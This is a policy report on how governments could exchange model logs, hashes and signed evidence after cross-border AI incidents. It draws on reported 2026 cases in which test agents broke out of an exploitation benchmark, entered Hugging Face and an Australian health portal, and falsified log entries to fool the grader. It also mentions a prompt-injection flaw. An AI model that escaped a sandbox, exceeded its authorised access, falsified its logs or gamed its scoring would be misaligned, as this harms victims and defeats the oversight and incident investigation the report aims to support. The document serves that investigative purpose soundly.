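# Exchanging model logs and other evidence between governments after a cross-border AI incident

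## What have governments agreed, and what would a data line add?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Some incidents cross borders, with the company that runs the system in one country and the damage in another. The two governments may then need to exchange evidence as well as warnings. This evidence would be records of what the system did, which model it was, and whether anybody has stopped it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements cover warnings only in outline and don't cover evidence. The exchange of evidence therefore still largely has to be designed, and the design can draw on recent incidents, older crisis links and cryptography.

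In a hypothetical case, a company in country A runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The agent enters a hospital's network in country B, copies files and shuts down the system that holds patient records. Technicians in B trace the intrusion to the company's servers. A few hours later, the government of A calls to say that the intrusion was an accident, that nobody ordered it, and that the company has switched the agent off.

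All of that may be true, but a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. The hospital's records show which passwords the intruder tried and which files it took, but not the instructions behind the attack, which are held by the company in A. Officials in B would have better grounds for believing the call if they could read the company's records, check that nobody had altered them, and compare them with the hospital's.

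The case is invented but close to reported events. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably concentrate on incidents about this serious, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### The records, and two ways of checking them

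The main piece of evidence is the model activity log, a time-ordered record of a model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and related system events. An invented entry from the hospital case might look like this:

```
time       02:17:41 UTC   (run 58213, step 212)
model      K-9, build 3
reasoning  Test server not answering. This address responds and
           looks like a copy of it. Trying the default password.
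tool call  remote login, host "records-2", user "admin"
result     login accepted, 1,140 files listed
operator   none present; task set at 21:05 UTC
```

A technician in B could gather from these lines that someone at the company set the task about five hours earlier and was no longer watching, and that the agent seems to have mistaken a hospital server for a test machine. If the 211 earlier steps are consistent with this, an accident begins to look plausible. But a forger could type the entry in a minute. An honest company could also hand over a false log without knowing it, if an AI agent has falsified it. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by falsifying logs.

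The "reasoning" line is an extract from the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Officials would most like to read this part of the log because it is the nearest thing there to a statement of purpose. Researchers disagree about how accurately such text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

The "model" line gives a product name, which does little to prove which model was involved. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, identify it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the developer (the company that trains a model and usually holds its logs) guards them as its most valuable secret. No government should expect to receive the weights of another country's model as evidence, but it may still want to confirm that the model its neighbour claims to have withdrawn is the one that did the damage.

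A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it can show whether anyone has changed the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Suppose A sends the hash of its log in the first hour and the log itself three days later. Technicians in B compute the hash again, and if the two strings match, nobody has changed the log since that first hour. The developer can also publish a hash of the model's weights without revealing the weights. If a copy later turns up on a server in a third country, anyone who has the file can check whether it is identical to the original.

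A digital signature links a file's hash to the company that sent it. The company holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. It uses the secret key to produce a code for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. The company cannot then easily disown what it sent. Neither the hash nor the signature shows whether the log was true to begin with.

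A notification is a short first message in which a government reports an incident and what it knows so far. Officials can send one by telephone within minutes, while many of the facts are still missing. An evidence package comes later and contains the logs, identifiers and supporting records that allow the receiver to check the notification. A data line is a link that governments would reserve for evidence packages, separate from the voice or text line for warnings.

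### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The incident channel grew out of a broader agreement to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The spokesman did not mention incidents.

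On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) notes that the Chinese state agency's account of the same meeting mentioned issues relating to AI but gave no specifics. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Keeping export controls separate probably helped, because if either side had tied the mechanism to the dispute over chips, every new chip rule would have put it at risk.

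The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) prints the two AI passages together, and they are nearly the same. In one sentence of each, the two countries agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November ("by November" in the American text).

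The American and Chinese passages differ visibly in their vocabulary. The American passage uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout, and Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is small, but two governments that want to fill in the same incident form will need a common term for AI.

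Alongside the AI items, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists that memorandum separately from the AI channel, which suggests that Beijing, at least, does not regard the channel as a military matter.

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described the arrangement as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports him saying that the wider dialogue was meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

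Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The details of the incident channel were still to come that day, and Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, expected the governments to define them within days. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI and that Washington had at first published no account of its own.

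The most concrete AI result came from a television interview the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump used his summit speech to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A binding duty to hand over evidence would be hard to reconcile with that position, which leaves voluntary arrangements.

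The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as topics for that meeting but does not mention the incident channel.

### What remains undefined

The two governments have announced a channel without saying what would trigger its use. Berkowitz pointed this out the day after the American announcement, and added that nobody had described the notices each side would send. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text would define an incident and who would staff each end of the line. He suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents. Neither Bessent's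 remarks after the meeting nor the press summaries of the Chinese readout answer his questions.

Analysts have suggested different criteria for using the line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan's threshold of serious physical or economic harm is much higher. Officials might use the line often under Triolo's definition, but it could go unused for a year under Chan's. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thought that anything involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

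Triolo also expected that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and some technical staff to do it. The order matters for evidence because a foreign ministry cannot forward a log it does not have or describe an incident that no company has reported to it.

Neither government's passage on AI mentions logs, evidence or a data link. The term "communication channel" is broad enough to include a data link, but in November Bessent described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other, which fits a warning line better.

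### The proposals behind the channel

The idea of such a line goes back at least to June 2024, when Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). He modeled it on the 1963 agreement that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow and on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which covered the use of that hotline for accidents with nuclear weapons. He was open to either a dedicated AI line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The 1971 agreement also provided for advance notice of missile launches, and by analogy he suggested that the United States and China might announce large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

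One of Ruhl's scenarios is a military version of the hospital case. An American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the People's Liberation Army to know that nobody intended what the system is doing. Ruhl argues persuasively that the call should be quick, but he does not discuss how the officer who answers could check what the caller says.

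After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked the idea out in more detail in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of a longer report. They provisionally recommend a voluntary bilateral channel, run by civilians, that both sides would keep in working order through routine exchanges. It would be "communication-only", with no enforceable commitments. They find the existing lines unsuitable partly because they lack technical experts and partly because they are slow or unreliable in a crisis. For example, the telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

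Their definition of an AI incident is narrower than the one at the start of this section, because the event must endanger human life or property in a way that calls for an urgent large-scale response. The hospital case might not qualify if staff had the records system running again by morning.

The proposal comes closest to evidence exchange when it says the channel would carry factual, technical information about incidents. Elmgren and Koh also suggest a standard notification template that draws on existing frameworks, such as the OECD's for reporting AI incidents. But they rule out using the channel for attribution, which means deciding who was behind an event, and they would send clearly adversarial incidents that have been traced to a state elsewhere. This is understandable, because a line that fills up with accusations will not last. In the hospital case, however, nobody in B yet knows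 whether the incident is adversarial. Whether it belongs on the channel depends on the answer, which the evidence would help to settle. A log that makes an accident more believable is already evidence about attribution, even if the two governments don't call it that.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS plan, by Godek and Elmgren, puts notification inside a permanent forum. The forum is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries hold regular talks on safety at sea. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying incidents, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and industry representatives. Evidence packages would fit most naturally into the reviews, because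 officials can hardly review an incident together if only one side has the records. Including industry would also help, because developers usually hold the logs.

### What a data line would add, and whether a warning line is enough

Political scientists call a message like A's phone call cheap talk, because A could say it just as easily if it were false. Christopher LaRoche described the resulting problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, in remarks that The Straits Times quoted. He called a hotline a step in the right direction, but thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

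Evidence helps to the extent that a guilty government would find it harder to produce than an innocent one would. A log is much harder to fake than a statement because it has to agree with thousands of entries in the hospital's own records, many of which the sender has never seen. To use invented numbers, suppose officials in B put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. The phone call leaves it at 30%, since both innocent and guilty governments would make it. If an innocent government had an 80% chance of sending a package that matches the hospital's records, and a guilty one had a 20% chance of faking a match, a matching package would cut the chance of an attack to about 10% (0.06 out of 0.62).

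A data line would also have more modest uses. Defenders in B need exact addresses, account names and file hashes, which are hard to take down accurately by telephone through an interpreter. A separate link would also keep a large transfer from delaying the next warning.

There is still a respectable case for stopping at the warning line. Most of a warning's benefit comes before anyone has decided whether to believe the explanation, because the hospital can disconnect its servers either way. Words alone have sometimes been enough between these two governments. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack, General Mark Milley reportedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. Ruhl counts this among the publicly known cases in which a line seems to have eased tension. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations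 thought the modest results of September might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. Logs also contain a lot of sensitive information, and Triolo said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

In the example above, if B expects a package and none arrives, its estimate of a deliberate attack rises from 30% to about 63% (0.24 out of 0.38). An innocent government that stays silent to protect a company's secrets or its own would then be worse off than if no data line existed. The penalty shrinks when packages are rare. If innocent governments sent one only 10% of the time and guilty ones faked one 2% of the time, silence would raise the estimate only to about 32%. This is a reason to start with a voluntary arrangement and to accept that governments will often send nothing.

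The case for a warning line alone is strongest in the first hours, and for incidents that both sides already regard as accidents. It is weaker when the receiver is deciding whether to retaliate. Milley was making a promise about his own conduct, which he could keep, whereas an official who phones about an AI agent is passing on what a company has told the government about a machine, and may be wrong in good faith. Governments could still send the logs later by some improvised route, as supporters of a warning line alone might reply, but the receiver cannot check a signature without the sender's public key, and has little reason to trust a key that arrives mid-crisis from the party under suspicion. Governments would therefore have to exchange keys beforehand, which would be worth doing even if they never built a separate link for data. The first warning by text could then include a signed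 hash of the log. This would add only a few lines and reveal practically nothing about the log's contents, and if the governments later decided to share the log, the receiver could check that it had not been changed since the warning.

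## What did logs show in the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident did not cross a border, but it has the fullest public record of any AI incident. The two companies compared their records, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' logs. Two governments would have to do much of this too, but on a larger scale and with more reason to distrust each other.

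### Matching two sets of records

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out onto the internet and picked up access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

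Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that sifts security alerts flagged the compromise, and the company then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face pieced these together from logs in an outside computing environment that the intruder had been using, but few victims will find any of an intruder's own records.

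Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation that found an outside storage account where the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face access keys.

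OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that the company had already replaced two of those keys after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches between the companies' separate records connected the two investigations within a day. Neither company had to rely on the other's word, and the matching details were short enough to fit in a text message.

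OpenAI's records also contained earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. About a week later the store crashed under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the store offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July.

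Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. If a foreign government had asked on 1 July whether anything was wrong, the company could have honestly said no.

### What the outside investigators could count

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

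OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. It also allowed them no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

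The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's activity and reasoning. The figure of more than 70,000 messages and files comes from the board. Its entries had to be short, so the agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. The investigators regrouped the 1.2 million entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand probable items that they did not sort.

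OpenAI searched its ExploitGym logs for the board's address and found it in 1,196 transcripts, which fits the published figure of roughly 1,200 participating agents. Of these transcripts, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack is less certain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and mark every agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking for exposed access keys. Counting only the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems would probably give a lower number.

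OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and then about 200 more, which it had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

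It then produced the larger set. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. Some transcripts still lacked stretches of activity, so the investigators estimate that they have records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The investigators don't accuse OpenAI of hiding anything in the first selection. Its staff had searched for the obvious signs of an intrusion during a busy week, and a company helping its foreign ministry would probably do the same. The findings changed with the larger set, from which the investigators first learned that some agents had successfully falsified log entries. If OpenAI had signed and hashed the first 285 transcripts, every signature and hash would have been valid, but the transcripts would still have omitted most of the attack.

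VOA's report that agents falsified logs to hide the break-in is only partly right. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them in small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the program they expected to mark their work. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed, but they thought it unlikely on a large scale because they would have expected to find some half-successful attempts.

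### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is a fair reading of the actions, but they would also be consistent with careful spying.

Wijk and his colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, came to a different view of the motive. Many of the agents had concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible by the permitted method. They could produce the right answer another way, but believed the scoring program would reject an answer not obtained as intended. On this account, they were mostly looking for information from Hugging Face about how the program worked.

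The main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An AI model tagged the motives in each agent's reasoning, and one agent could have several. It tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scoring program and 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' test runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it tagged about 60% with the scoring program and about 30% with solutions or test runs.

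The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. On these numbers, Hugging Face's explanation looks incomplete rather than wrong. OpenAI's report, published the same day, is closer to Hugging Face's version. The two reports also differ in smaller details. For example, OpenAI says an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face keys on 10 July, while the investigators mention two working ones.

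A foreign government would care much more about whether a person had ordered the attack, and the logs were clearer on that. They contained the agents' instructions, which were to attack a test target through one specified flaw, and the agents' own remarks that they were going beyond those instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to alert a human. They found between three and six that had considered it, but none that had done it.

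This is good evidence of an accident if the logs are genuine and the chains of thought are a reasonable guide to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for each set of data.

### What the investigators could not establish

One problem was that the transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. The investigators estimated the times in between from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so they could test this method, and most of the estimates were quite accurate. A victim trying to match an intruder's actions to its own records would want the exact times of all of them.

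Agents could have deleted or edited messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under study. By then, they had gained administrator control of the system that stored the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also had far too much to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis contained mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent being studied. In one case it described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the disguise was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken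 part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The outsiders also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. Other governments worried about the model would want those steps taken, but they left the outsiders with no way to test how the model behaved or confirm the shutdown themselves. The outsiders never found out why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

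### The Medicare portal

Three weeks earlier, an agent run by the American developer OpenAI had breached an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregate statistics and no medical histories or bank details.

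Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts of the case give both dates, and two governments comparing logs would first have to agree on a time zone.

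Nobody in Australia noticed at the time that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. OpenAI found the breach while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way round. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports his promise that an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

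OpenAI told the Australian government four weeks after that. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

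On 15 September, Services Australia's technicians confirmed that the flaw was real, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. The technicians then searched the agency's logs for anything the AI agent had done that OpenAI had left out of its email. On 16 September the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, asked OpenAI for more context. A day later it helped arrange a call for the following week with the company's security team in San Francisco.

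The timeline up to 19 September, when the prime minister's office learned of the breach, includes the offer of evidence, the request for context and several discussions with OpenAI, but no transfer of model logs. For those nine days, Australian officials seem to have been comparing their own logs with a summary written by OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

The agency's logs, like the hospital's in the invented case, could not show what the developer had asked the agent to do. They were also weak evidence that nothing else had happened, since nobody had noticed the original breach in them. On 18 September, while the logs were still under review, officials told the responsible minister in a briefing that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or of any continuing access. This closely follows the wording of OpenAI's email, so the government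 had made the company's assurance part of its own assessment before the agency finished checking it.

The two sides also had to settle who would speak in public. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that a partial warning is better than a late one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian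 government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 and had promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. With this much data, any government that asks a developer for logs will have to specify which ones.

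OpenAI alone had decided whether to tell anyone, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* pointed out in covering Australia's plans for mandatory reporting.

### How long the warnings took

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
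| OpenAI's discovery | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI's notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First publication | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| From first access to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

In the Medicare case, the email came just under 83 days after the access. The dates are 84 days apart if the access is dated in American time and the email in Australian time.

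OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that set off its investigation, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Part of the explanation is that Hugging Face had already gone public and its staff could recognise the keys OpenAI had found, while Services Australia did not know that anything had happened and so was not asking questions. A data line that carried evidence only on request would therefore not have helped Australia until September.

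Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but the company told the Sydney inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured tests going back to April.

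Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life, which calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test on its own and entering real systems. Anthropic's dates make it doubtful that this case was the first. The known order of such events depends on how far back each developer has searched its logs, and it may change again as OpenAI searches its 50 petabytes of logs.

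### When the developer accuses a foreign state

In these cases, developers were reporting on their own agents and had an interest in describing what happened as an accident. In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack organisations in an espionage campaign that the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic held the logs, and outside security specialists complained that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check its claims.

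A developer's logs can show what a customer asked a model to do and what the model did, but logs alone can't show who employs the customer. Investigators have to establish that from other evidence, and they may not want to reveal how they got that evidence. Victims of such a campaign could at least compare the developer's account of the attacks with their own records, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic did not name the targets, so outside readers had nothing to compare its account with.

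Sending evidence of this kind to the other government would also be riskier than sending the logs of an accident. If Washington passed the GTG-1002 logs to Beijing, it would show the accused state how its operators had given themselves away, and Beijing would have good reason to dispute the evidence publicly even as it learned from it. Elmgren and Koh's proposal to exclude hostile incidents traced to a state from the channel makes sense here. The channel would still be open to cases like the Medicare breach, where the developer admits that the agent was its own and the victim wants to know what the agent did.

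## What evidence would the other government need, and how soon?

After a foreign AI agent breaks into a government's systems, that government will want to know whose agent it was, whether anybody intended the break-in, whether the agent is still running, what it touched, and whether it could happen again. Answering these questions requires different records, some much more sensitive than others. A developer can share a shutdown time in the first hour at little risk. The full activity log may contain customers' data, other victims' passwords and a working method of attack, so any developer will think hard before sending it to a rival state.

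Two papers list the records that investigators need after an incident with an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts them into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts for a longer list. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote it for attacks on agents, but they think it could also serve when the agent did the damage, as in OpenAI's case. Neither paper is about exchanges between governments. The table regroups many of their items under the receiving government's questions. The grouping, the sensitivity ratings and additions such as shutdown records are this report's own.

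| Question | Record | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system is it? | Model and version identifiers | Low, unless the model is unreleased |
| | Hash of the weights | Low |
| | Account data: who ran the agent | High: personal data, possibly a state's operators |
| Was the act intended? | Operator instructions | Medium to high: business secrets |
| | Prompts, outputs and chain of thought | High: customers' data and details of how the model works |
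| Is it still running? | Shutdown records | Low |
| | Access records: who or what could start the model | High: a guide to the developer's security |
| What did it touch? | Tool calls, with the replies | High: attack methods and passwords |
| | Network records: addresses and times | Low for the receiver's own systems, high for other victims' |
| Could it happen again? | Records of changes to the model and its safeguards | High: remaining weaknesses |

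Identifying the model is not urgent at first. Investigators often cannot tell which AI system caused an incident, how somebody had modified it or where else it is running, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. But victims see the network traffic rather than the model's weights, and Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations without needing to identify the model. The hash of the weights can wait until somebody has to check a copy of the model or confirm its withdrawal.

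The operator may have ordered the attack, the agent may have gone beyond its instructions, or somebody in a third country may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in something it read. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details that would explain why the assistant complied. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts that followed it and the assistant's reasoning. A foreign government would therefore need to see the web pages and messages that the agent had read, as well as a log of its actions.

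Pustozerova and colleagues also want the record to distinguish what an agent could do by design from what it did. Evidence that an agent was allowed to use a remote login tool doesn't show that anyone ordered it to use the tool on a hospital. They would record the whole chain of delegation as well, because an agent often receives its task from another agent. The receiving agent's log then begins with the other agent's instruction, and nobody could tell from that log alone whether a person was behind the task.

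They would also record the access keys that an agent used. A key that still works would give the receiver access too, so its owner should cancel it before the evidence is sent. Alternatively, the sender can supply only a hash of the key, which the owner can compare with hashes of its own keys.

### Saving the logs before anyone explains them

The developer should copy everything that might be relevant before its staff decide what happened, because people who have settled on an explanation tend to keep only the records relevant to it. OpenAI could fill the gaps in its first selection of transcripts only because it still had the rest. The risk of leaving out important records is greater between two governments, since the sender does not know what is in the receiver's records. For example, a failed login that looks trivial in one country may match an entry in the other's logs.

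Some of this material disappears within minutes. Pustozerova and colleagues note that text planted to mislead an agent may exist only just before or during a run, so they want developers to store everything the model could read, in a form that resists tampering. Companies delete other records on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs it covers, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to the logs of the agent that entered the Medicare portal, it would have deleted them around 19 July, the day of the alert that led the company to start looking.

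Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence if its working memory is erased when it shuts down. Once the harm has ended, technicians should suspend the run and copy the agent's memory before shutting it down. If hospital systems are still failing, technicians should stop the agent at once, even if that erases its memory.

A party can save a record without committing to send it. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a developer keeps from the part it discloses, and they warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company reveal secrets in the report. Between rivals, this risk is a good reason to let the sender decide what to release.

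### When evidence should start to flow

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, an April 2026 study by Gomez, Ball and colleagues, considers whether an incident is serious enough to involve other governments. They reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53), and incident rules from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They kept eight of 27 possible criteria and arranged them as a flowchart.

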